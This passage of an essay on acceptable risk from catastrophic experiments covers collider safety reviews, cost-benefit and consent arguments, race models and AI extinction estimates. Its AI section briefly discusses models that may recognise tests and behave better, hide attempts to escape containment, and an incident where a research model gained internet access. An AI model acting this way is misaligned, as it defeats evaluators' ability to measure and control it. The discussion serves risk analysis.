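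Calogero also recognized that small permitted risks add up. If six billion people each had the right to run a one-in-a-trillion annual risk of ending the world, the total risk would be about 0.6% a year, and humanity would be unlikely to last many more centuries. His limit therefore suits only large projects, of which there are few. He wanted special attention given to smaller work that many laboratories could do, such as some genetic engineering.

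### Posner's costs and benefits

Richard Posner, the judge who wanted a federal board to vet dangerous research, used cost-benefit analysis, which compares a precaution's yearly cost with the yearly loss it is expected to prevent. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), he applied it to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. He thought warning sirens and better emergency services would probably have been worth the money, but moving people away from the coast would usually cost more than it saved.

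*The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of Posner's book, includes his calculation for RHIC. Posner supposed that the research was worth $250 million a year, which gave the collider a net benefit of $400 million after its costs. He valued the loss of the Earth at $600 trillion and assumed an annual probability of 10⁻⁷. The risk then costs $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting, leaving a net loss of $100 million.

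The $600 trillion covers six billion deaths, doubled to allow for future people, at $50,000 a life. Economists usually value a life in a rich country at a few million dollars, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. Posner cut the value drastically for probabilities below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore risks that small. Parson found none of his reasons remotely persuasive. The cut also makes killing all of humanity count as a smaller loss than killing a quarter of it. For a smaller, more likely asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, Posner went back to $2 million a life, for a total of $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for killing everyone.

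With conventional values, the loss of the Earth would cost 40 to 100 times as much, and the risk from RHIC would come to between $20 billion and $50 billion. But Posner's probability could just as easily be too high, because he picked 10⁻⁷ from between the two groups of physicists' upper bounds and treated it as an estimate. With the main bound from Dar's group, the cost of the risk falls to $10 million, and with the most favourable one from Brookhaven it falls to $10,000. Parson concluded that a defensible change to one number could reverse the verdict, and that a government would probably do the sums afterwards to justify a choice it had already made between prudence and ambition.

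That seems right about RHIC, though Parson also saw some good in the exercise because it makes people ask what the research is worth and affirms that the public may control it. Martin and Pindyck (2014) later showed a deeper problem with the method in *Averting Catastrophes*. Simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when society faces several possible catastrophes, so a government can't judge each one separately.

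For *The End of the World As We Know It?*, Hemel asked several Harvard physicists about Posner's book. One of them, Gary Feldman, objected more bluntly that weighing risks against benefits is useful only if there is a risk, and that this one was "sufficiently close to zero" for the analysis not to help. If he was right, there is no meaningful probability to multiply by the population or by a price. His objection depends, however, on how sure anyone can be that the argument for a near-zero risk is correct.

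### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose that a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Nobody can be certain of that, so the total risk has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

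Suppose one argument in a thousand of this apparent quality has a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if this one is flawed is also one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens anyway is 0.999 × 10⁻⁹, or almost exactly one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. For a population of 6.5 billion, expected deaths rise from about 6.5 to about 6,500. The total would still be one in a million if the report had concluded that a catastrophe was impossible.

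Assuming that one argument in a thousand is flawed is not pessimistic. A study of medical journals estimated that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and most retractions come from honest mistakes. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues concede that physicists may be more reliable than medical researchers. But Jaffe's panel, in a paper on whether the Earth would survive, made an error of eleven powers of ten in its estimate for black holes.

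The extra term matters only when the reported risk is very small. If a report puts a risk at 10%, an additional one in 100,000 makes no difference. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report says, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more.

Ord and colleagues considered the chance of error in the safety arguments for both colliders. The paper by Dar's group takes about 30 steps to reach its bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the bound. Ord and colleagues rated Giddings and Mangano's paper on black holes at the LHC more highly, because its arguments from evaporation, electric charge and old white dwarfs are layered, with each covering some of the ways the one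 before it could fail.

"Probing the Improbable" argues that the LHC's safety report should not be the last word. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the report's argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. The paper argues that assuming this without a substantive argument would be overly bold.

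The formula is correct, so the dispute is about that last number, and here they are probably too hard on CERN. Flawed arguments for true conclusions are very common. The 1999 error about black holes at RHIC did no harm, and neither did the loopholes that physicists found in the strangelet bounds. A flaw in the white-dwarf argument would bring disaster only if all the other conditions for a dangerous black hole also held. Anyone who finds each of those unlikely will put the chance far below 0.15%. But that takes judgement about the physics, and CERN's published reviews did not give a figure. The nearest thing to one was Mangano's remark at a conference in Oxford, reported in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, that the probability of disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be confident enough in a chain of reasoning to justify a number that small, because the chance of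 an undetected mistake is much larger.

Some people worried that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that the pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel. They also applied the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is mistaken and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the combined estimate to about one in ten million.

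### Castle Bravo

Their best example of a flawed calculation is Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test whose fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which neutrons turn into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and assumed that the more common lithium-7 would contribute very little. But the bomb's fastest neutrons split lithium-7 too, producing more tritium, and Ord and colleagues attribute most of the energy to lithium-7. The designers knew the underlying theory, but their model omitted a reaction. They made this mistake in a field with excellent data, with the military paying close attention and lives at stake.

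A similar omission would have mattered in the 1946 calculation on igniting the atmosphere. If some overlooked reaction had tripled the energy that hot air gains, the lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to about 0.5, and the calculation would have shown that the air could burn. Correcting the exaggerated cross section would have brought the factor back to roughly 1, leaving no margin. The Earth would still have been safe, because the Trinity bomb was more than 100 million times too small to heat enough air. Because a second, separate reason can hold when the first fails, Ord and colleagues recommend having both when assessing a possible catastrophe. They also recommend that outsiders repeat the calculations, and they endorse Calogero's idea of a red team whose job is to show that there is a danger.

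### Evidence that only survivors can collect

Five years after RHIC began running, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified a gap in the cosmic-ray argument that the reviewers had missed. The argument relies on the Earth having survived billions of years of natural collisions, but observers could only ever find that their own planet had survived. Suppose vacuum decay destroys a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years. In a large enough universe, a few places would escape by luck, and everyone able to count past collisions would live in one of them. They would find the same record of harmless collisions as people in a universe where vacuum decay never happens.

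Geologists face the same problem when they look for past disasters. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses the example of a giant volcanic eruption. A very destructive one could happen tomorrow, but people can't expect to find traces of one so recent and destructive that it would have prevented their existence.

Safety reviews can avoid this problem by using evidence from objects whose destruction would not have killed the observer. The masses of the planets from Mercury to Neptune affect one another's orbits, so astronomers know that none of them has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Many stars are more than ten billion years old. These observations count against the strangelet and black hole scenarios. CERN's later argument from white dwarfs also avoids the problem, since a white dwarf could vanish without hurting anyone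 on Earth.

This test doesn't work for vacuum decay because its effects travel at the speed of light, so nobody can see another planet being destroyed until the same bubble arrives. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the Earth's age. Habitable planets have been forming for most of the universe's history, and the Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions would have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. From an estimate of when habitable planets formed, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. Jaffe's panel had suggested that natural events trigger them at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would. Dividing by a thousand gave an accelerator risk below 10⁻¹² a year, which they called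 "reassuringly small".

Adrian Kent disagreed in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If planets perish at a constant rate after they form, a late planet is as likely as an early one to survive long enough to produce observers, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the rate. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument works only for a catastrophe that would also have stopped the planet from forming. It doesn't apply to asteroids, which can't destroy a planet before it exists, and probably doesn't apply to strangelets, which would be unlikely to remain nearby until a planet formed.

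He is right about asteroids and strangelets, but vacuum decay would have stopped the Earth from forming, and Tegmark and Bostrom needed their argument most for that case. Their argument also leaves Jaffe's bound on vacuum decay almost intact. One catastrophe per billion years would mean about 14 since the Big Bang instead of none, which would weaken the bound for iron collisions from 2 × 10⁻³⁶ to roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁵.

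Kent's other, more serious criticism of the 10⁻¹² figure is that the factor of a thousand depends on favourable assumptions about strangelets. Under the cautious assumptions that Jaffe's panel also considered, the factor is only about ten, and nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being correct is small compared with 10⁻¹². He added that even a one-in-a-trillion annual risk of destroying the Earth would not be reassuring, because it is a thousand times the limit that the rules for nuclear waste would imply.

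### A limit agreed beforehand

Nobody had set a limit on acceptable risk before any of the three reviews. In each case, physicists did the calculation first, and then they or their colleagues decided whether the result was good enough.

Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk first. Researchers would then find out, well before an experiment, whether they could guarantee staying within it, and experts with no stake in the project would join the debate. He didn't expect everyone to settle on a single number like 10⁻²⁰, but thought a range of carefully argued opinions would be an improvement. Calogero also wanted assessors without vested interests, but admitted that the people who know most about an experiment are often the most eager to see its results. That is a good reason to have physicists calculate the risk and other people set the limit, since setting it requires no knowledge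 of strangelets.

A strict limit is hard to use because safety arguments can themselves be flawed. If one argument in a thousand is flawed, a single argument can demonstrate a risk below 10⁻¹⁵ only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, is below 10⁻¹², which no reviewer could show. Even three independent arguments of the same quality would all be flawed one time in a billion, and arguments about the same physics are rarely independent. A workable rule would therefore have to set how small the risk must be, how much allowance reviewers must make for their own mistakes, and how many separate lines of evidence they need. It would also need some test of which dangers to take seriously, since otherwise a frightening enough scenario could block any project. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses that worry and notes that it hardly applies to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from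 tiny.

Waste regulation shows that a government can set such a limit in advance. The British board published its objectives for radioactive waste in 1992, so anyone planning a site could learn beforehand what they would have to prove. RHIC's reviewers had no such document in 1999, when the collider was nearly finished.

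## The risk one nation would accept and the risk the world would accept

Kent and Posner counted everyone alive when they asked what risk was acceptable. Governments usually give priority to their own citizens, and a simple model shows how much the risk a nation would accept can then differ from the risk the world would accept.

### Two limits from one formula

Suppose a project brings the world a total gain *B* if it goes well and kills everyone with probability *p*. There are *N* people, and each life has a value *v* in the same units as the gain. The expected loss is *p* × *v* × *N*, so the world should accept the risk only if

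*p* < *B* / (*vN*)

A global planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses, would use this limit. A nation with a share *b* of the gain and a share *n* of the people compares *bB* with *p* × *v* × *nN*, so its limit is

*p* < (*b*/*n*) × *B* / (*vN*)

This is the world's limit multiplied by *b*/*n*. (The gain arrives only if the disaster doesn't happen, so strictly the rule applies to the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). For small risks the difference is negligible.)

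The table assumes a gain of $80 billion, a population of 8 billion and a value of $10 million per life. American policymakers use roughly that value, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

| | Share of people | Share of gain | Gain | Value of lives at stake | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
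| The world | 100% | 100% | $80 billion | $80 quadrillion | 1 in a million |
| The nation with the project | 4% | 30% | $24 billion | $3.2 quadrillion | 7.5 in a million |
| Another nation of the same size | 4% | 1% | $0.8 billion | $3.2 quadrillion | 0.25 in a million |

If the true risk is five in a million, the nation with the project gains $24 billion and has an expected loss of $16 billion, so it goes ahead. Everyone else gains $56 billion and has an expected loss of $384 billion.

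The nation developing the technology accepts too much risk even though its own citizens would die with everyone else. With ordinary pollution, a country whose factory smoke all drifts over the border has no selfish reason to limit it. With extinction, a nation bears its full share of the harm, and the risk it would accept differs from the risk the world would accept only because its share of the gain differs from its share of the harm. A nation with 4% of the world's people and 4% of the gain would accept the same risk as the global planner.

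The world's limit is also the average of the national limits, weighted by population, so if one nation's limit is above it, some other nation's must be below it. When any nation can go ahead alone, the one with the largest gain per person sets the risk for everybody.

Spending on precautions raises a similar problem. Suppose the developer could spend $1 billion on further tests that cut the risk by one in ten million. The tests would save the world $8 billion in expected losses, but only $320 million of that would go to the developer's own citizens. A nation that counted only its own citizens would skip the tests. The level of risk that is best for it alone, its national optimum, is therefore higher than the global planner's optimum, even if it shares the gains equally with everyone.

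### Changing the assumptions

Rich people pay more to avoid a given risk of death. If the developer in the table values a life at five times the world average, the highest risk it would accept falls from 7.5 times the world's limit to 1.5 times. A poor nation might value a life at a tenth of the average, because its people need the money for other things. With 4% of the people and 1% of the gain, its limit would rise from a quarter of the world's to 2.5 times. But these valuations reflect only how badly people need money, so a planner who valued every life equally would not count deaths in the poor nation at a tenth of the average.

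*Future generations.* Counting people not yet born lowers both limits by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same, provided each nation expects to keep its share of the world's population. If the world counts future people and the developer doesn't, the ratio would grow by a factor of about ten million, using Kent's rough figure of 10¹⁷ future lives.

*Harm short of extinction.* When a disaster would kill only some people, the nation's share of the deaths replaces its share of the population in the formula. If the developer has 30% of the gain and would suffer 1% of the deaths, it would accept a risk 30 times as high as the world would. France's atmospheric tests in the Pacific are an example, because the fallout came down far from mainland France. A developer's share of the deaths can also exceed its share of the gain. If a black hole had behaved as Plaga feared and devastated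 the area around CERN, the host countries would have suffered first.

*Fear of a rival.* Suppose the developer believes that a rival will finish the project if it doesn't, and that coming second would cost it $100 billion. Avoiding that loss raises its gain from $24 billion to $124 billion and its limit to about 39 times the world's. Much of that $100 billion is not a gain for the world, because it comes at the rival's expense. The rival can make the same calculation, which would raise its limit too.

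### Trinity and the colliders

The gain from the atomic bomb was military and went mainly to one side. The United States had about 6% of the world's people in 1945, so if it had received the whole gain, the highest risk acceptable to it would have been about 16 times the highest acceptable to the world. This overstates the difference, because people under Japanese occupation also stood to gain from an earlier end to the war. Japan stood to lose from the bomb, so no risk would have been acceptable to it.

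Dividing Compton's reported limit of three in a million by the factor of 16 would give a world limit of about one in five million. But Compton was weighing two dangers that reached far beyond the United States, Nazi rule and the end of mankind, rather than only American interests. His case shows that a decision-maker in one nation can try to apply the world's standard, although nobody outside that nation can check whether he has applied it properly.

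The colliders are harder to place because physicists published what they learned, making it open to everyone, while the jobs and most of the prestige stayed local. If a tenth of the value was local and everyone shared the rest equally, the United States, with 4.5% of the world's people, would have accepted up to about 3.1 times as much risk from RHIC as the world would. CERN's members, with about 7%, would have accepted up to about 2.3 times as much from their own collider. If half the value was local, the figures would be about 12 and 8.

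These calculations leave out the cost, which the host governments mostly paid. A nation that pays for a collider and gives away the results may gain less than its share, so a purely selfish government might refuse one that the world ought to want. National interest was therefore a fairly weak reason to accept too much risk from these colliders.

The scientists' own interests were a stronger reason. Jones's figures imply that an American would want about $100,000 to accept a 1% chance of death. On the same terms, a physicist whose career gained $100,000 in value from a collider would accept a 1% chance that it would destroy the Earth, if he counted only his own life. Nobody behaved like this, because physicists also care about their families and everyone else. But the calculation shows how little protection self-preservation gives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that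 selfish actors who want to survive should still take bigger gambles with AI than humanity should.

### The unilateralist's curse

Nations that put the world's interests first could still take too much risk, because each has to judge the project for itself and some will judge it wrongly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that when any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

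Suppose five nations could each carry out a harmful project, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is worth doing. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty nations it is 88%. Bostrom and his co-authors give an example in which twenty nations can each cool the Earth by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it and one decides in favour, so the Earth cools.

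They also modelled each actor's estimate of a project's value as off by a random amount, typically about one unit. If the true value is minus one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead reaches about 50% with only four actors. Errors in their model are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, but only the optimistic ones lead to action.

The best remedy is a vote. If the five nations in the example agreed to follow the majority, the project would go ahead only if at least three were wrong, which has a probability of about 0.9%. Actors who can't communicate should require a higher estimated value before going ahead than they would if deciding alone, since going ahead means that others have probably judged the project less favourably. In the model, two actors should each require an estimated value of at least 0.54, and four should each require 1.

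Deferring to the law works inside a country but not between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every scientist obeys national law, a project will take place in the nation whose government judges it most favourably. They also ask who should vote. Counting only nations able to carry out the project could bias the result, because some nations that thought it was a bad idea may have stopped working on it and so lack the ability.

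The curse is weaker when the actors tend to make the same mistakes. If five governments all rely on the same physicists, they will probably be right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrong decision stays nearer 10% than 41%. The curse also requires several actors, and in 1999 only Brookhaven was about to collide gold nuclei at RHIC's energies. The early history of the bomb is a better example. Joseph Rotblat, who later left Los Alamos, realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and his co-authors, started the British bomb project.

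*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that much of human progress came from people who acted without permission. Bostrom and his co-authors concede this, citing among other examples Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which most of his colleagues would presumably have voted against. But they answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little rashness helped. A simpler answer for extinction risks is that a society can learn from a bad leak or a failed invention and keep the benefits of the good ones, but it can't learn from a project that kills everyone.

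### Economic growth against extinction

Jones had earlier asked, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In the paper's first model, AI raises annual growth from the 2% typical of the United States to 10%, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times the average person's annual consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer. In the model, it is best to keep using the AI until the multiple reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

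How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure as risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of income adds the same benefit, and society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2, each further doubling adds much less, and the best choice is to stop after four and a half years with a 4% risk. At 3, the acceptable risk is about 2%. When Jones doubled the annual risk to 2%, the target multiple fell to five, below today's six, so the best choice was never to start.

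These limits are millions of times higher than the ones Kent proposed, partly because Jones assumed an enormous gain. Making the gain infinite doesn't raise the limit much for cautious people. With a risk aversion of 2, an AI that delivered unlimited wealth at once would justify a 7% risk. Longer lives would matter more. If AI also halved death rates, the limit with fast but finite growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because people can weigh years of life gained directly against years lost.

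Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people think extinction is worse. He also assumes that everyone gets the same growth, and population cancels out of his formula, so a nation and the world would choose the same risk. His results would need adjusting for a nation that keeps most of the gain. Even apart from this, he expects people to differ in the risk they would accept. The poor have more to gain from a rise in living standards and should accept larger gambles, provided they receive the gains. In 2025 slides, Jones raises the possibility that entrepreneurs are less risk averse than others.

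Jones's later paper on spending gives some reason to expect that nations acting selfishly would be cautious. He used American incomes, put the risk from AI at about 1% and gave no value to future generations. Averaging over ten million simulations, he found that society should spend about 8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, although the best amount was zero in a third of them. He also wrote that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on others that the companies don't pay for, and that the outcome is almost certainly inefficient without intervention.

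Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further than Jones. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life if the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the simple model again, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40.

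The 97% comes from his simplest model, which compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes the AI safer, he often finds that a delay is better, and for many assumptions he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it. He deliberately leaves out future generations. Even among people alive today, the best date would differ, since the old, the sick and the poor should want to launch earlier than people who are healthy and comfortable.

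### When two nations race

Several recent papers replace the single planner with competitors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players each choose to be safe or unsafe, and an unsafe player loses everything with probability *p*. If both are safe, each earns 59 points. If only one is unsafe, it earns 121.6 if it avoids that loss, and the safe player earns 5.4. If both are unsafe, each earns 68 if it avoids the loss.

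If the rival is safe, safety is the better choice when 59 is more than 121.6 × (1 − *p*), so when the risk *p* is above about 51%. If the rival is unsafe, the risk has to be above about 92%. Between those figures, both players can stay safe or both can stay unsafe, depending on what each expects of the other.

In this game the disaster ruins only the player who took the risk, whereas extinction would ruin both. Suppose an unsafe rival would kill everyone with probability *p*, and joining the race would add no further danger. Staying safe would then be worth 5.4 × (1 − *p*) and being unsafe 68 × (1 − *p*), so being unsafe is better for any *p* below 1. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that a bigger catastrophe makes a race that has already begun more harmful but doesn't slow it.

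The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If each unsafe player adds a separate risk, joining the race multiplies the 68 by (1 − *p*) twice, and the limit is again 92%. Tan also assumes that the rival will press ahead whatever happens. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players decide before the race starts and both can hold back if the harm from disaster outweighs the advantage of being first.

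Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result for two states that can either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think losing control would be bad enough, each should pause even if the other doesn't. If they fear it less, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. In another case, the leader pauses, but the weaker state sees a chance to overtake and races. A pause becomes easier when winning is worth less, which is like lowering the winner's share of the gain in the simple model.

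Firms may also restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that run a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the risk is low and wait for safety research to catch up if it is high. At levels in between, either can happen. The firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, so they can restrain themselves without caring about anyone else. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

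Restraint by one side alone can backfire. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), when the follower kept racing, one limit on development raised the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and another raised it to 87%. These high figures come from the model's assumptions, but the reason for the increase is general, because slowing the leader gives a less careful follower more time to cause the disaster. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), rivals who care more about relative strength than absolute safety also end up with less safety than would be best for the world.

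Tan proposes two remedies that fit the simple model. Making the developer liable for the harm raises its expected loss, though nobody could collect damages after an extinction. Sharing the prize reduces the developer's portion of the gain. In the example, the developer would have to give up 26 of the 30 percentage points it holds before it made the same choice as the world.

### The argument from consent

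Even a perfect global planner would add up gains and losses for people who had never agreed to the gamble. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who could save a family five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, at a 1% risk of killing them all. Unlike the planner, the driver asks the family first, and they refuse.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University in Sweden, makes the same complaint about Bostrom's calculation. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds, and the patient in Bostrom's analogy is the whole human race. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk, let alone 95%, for the chance of living to a thousand. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's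 population.

Bostrom's paper gives the strongest reply. About 170,000 people die every day, and the people a cure would save have not consented to wait for it. On this view, nobody can avoid choosing for others, so the sensible choice is the one with the best expected result. Governments also impose small risks without asking each person, for example when they let aircraft fly over houses.

The reply works better within a country than between countries. People under a flight path can vote, use the airport and expect the same rules to protect them elsewhere. A foreigner at risk from another nation's project may have none of these. The lack of a neutral option also doesn't mean that whoever has the technology should choose. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that acceptable levels of harm need democratic deliberation, and that AI companies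 and safety organisations have instead promoted limits skewed by talk of an arms race.

Requiring every government's consent could block good projects, because the unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If 190 governments each had a veto and a 1% chance of wrongly using it, they would block a good project 85% of the time. A majority vote avoids this, but it lets the majority impose the risk on everyone else.

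Payment could narrow the disagreement. Suppose the risk in the first example is one in two million, half the world's limit. The nation with 1% of the gain receives $0.8 billion and has an expected loss of $1.6 billion, so it refuses. A payment of a little over $0.8 billion would win its consent, and the project's winners could easily afford it. At any risk below the world's limit, the total gain is large enough to compensate every nation, while above the limit no division of the gain could satisfy them all. Asking for consent would therefore test whether a project was worth its risk to the world, if nations answered honestly and the gain could be transferred. A military lead can't be transferred in this way, because sharing it would destroy it. Some people would also refuse any payment for a risk to their children.

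## Whether the risk from frontier AI can be calculated in the same way

A government that weighs its share of a project's gain against its share of the danger needs some idea of how large the danger is. In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who with Bostrom had found the survivorship problem in the cosmic-ray argument twenty years earlier, called on any company building superintelligence to calculate the Compton constant, his name for the probability that humans will lose control of it. "They have to calculate the percentage," he told the Guardian, in remarks repeated in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He thought that if several companies calculated the figure by an agreed method, it would create political pressure for safety rules.

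Tegmark's own figure was about 90%. It came from work with three of his students on how well people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves, with help from weaker AI systems that they already trust. The result depends on how far ahead the new system is and how quickly supervision fails as the gap widens, and nobody has measured either for a superintelligence. The 90% is an estimate of the risk only if somebody builds such a system. It is 300,000 times Compton's reported three in a million. The name "Compton constant" is slightly unfortunate because Tegmark's figure comes from a model, while Compton's has no known calculation behind it.

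### What the physicists had to work with

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk to web developers, opens with the Trinity calculation and attributes the physicists' confidence to laws of nuclear reactions that were simple and fairly well understood. Nobody has such laws for machine intelligence. AI developers can predict quite well how accurately a model of a given size will guess the next piece of a text, which they measure with a score called perplexity. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to use perplexity, alongside other tests, as a common measure of progress. But a perplexity score doesn't show which new abilities a model will gain as its guesses improve, or what it will do with them.

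The Los Alamos theorists could also exaggerate the danger without making the calculation useless. A nitrogen nucleus is only so big, so they had good reason to stop at a cross section of 2 barns. For AI, the equivalent is to assume that a model is trying to escape and hiding it, then ask whether its developers could still contain it. This is a sensible question, and developers can test it on the models they have. But nobody knows the most that a system more capable than its testers could do, so the only fully pessimistic assumption is that it would find a way out, which makes the probability of escape 100%.

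Zucker and Reynolds could also replace a guess about nitrogen with a measurement, because two nuclei collide in the same way in an accelerator and in a fireball. An AI model's behaviour in a test is a less reliable guide to how it will behave in use, because it may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. Nobody has yet built the model that matters most, so any measurement has to come from a weaker one.

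The collider reviewers had evidence from billions of years of cosmic rays, and it is hard to find similar evidence for AI. One could count the models already in use. In November 2026, Kauk collected answers from 241 general-purpose models made by 33 developers for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). If each model was a separate trial that could have ended in catastrophe and didn't, the reasoning used for colliders implies that the risk per model is at most about 3/241, or 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to three in a million would take a million harmless models.

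Even the 1.2% applies only to models like those 241. Jaffe's panel could cite the safe record of older accelerators because it had reasons to think that strangelets form more easily at lower energies. AI systems presumably become more dangerous as they become more capable, so the record of weaker systems is weaker evidence of safety. The one relevant natural precedent is the appearance of humans, which went badly for the other apes, although they did not design us as we design AI. Astronomers have seen no sign of runaway machines elsewhere in the galaxy, but that is little evidence of safety unless we know how many civilisations have built advanced AI.

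Unlike the physicists who assessed atmospheric ignition, AI researchers can study small failures. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days that autumn after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Engineers can use incidents like this to learn how safeguards fail and to repair them, but not to estimate how often a failure would turn into a catastrophe, because none has.

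### The estimates people give

The most often quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One version of the question asked, with no deadline, how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of power by humanity. Its 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from zero to 70%. For a version limited to the next 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

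Another version asked respondents to suppose that AI could outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome. Across the survey's different wordings, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

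These answers are now three years old, and AI has improved enormously since. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a newer survey, in which people at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. That figure isn't directly comparable, because they had chosen to attend, picked from broad ranges instead of writing a number, and answered a slightly different question. In a 2022 tournament, people with strong records of predicting world events also disagreed with experts in the field, giving estimates about ten times lower.

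Company leaders have given numbers too. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", without giving a figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 10–30% for Elon Musk. Its figures for researchers range from 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, and it warns that people mean different things by "catastrophe".

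A few people have tried to estimate the risk by breaking it into parts. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, combined the probabilities of the conditions that would all have to hold for an out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe, allowing for very wide uncertainty about each, and arrived at about 1.6%.

| Source of the figure | Probability of what | Figure | Multiple of three in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
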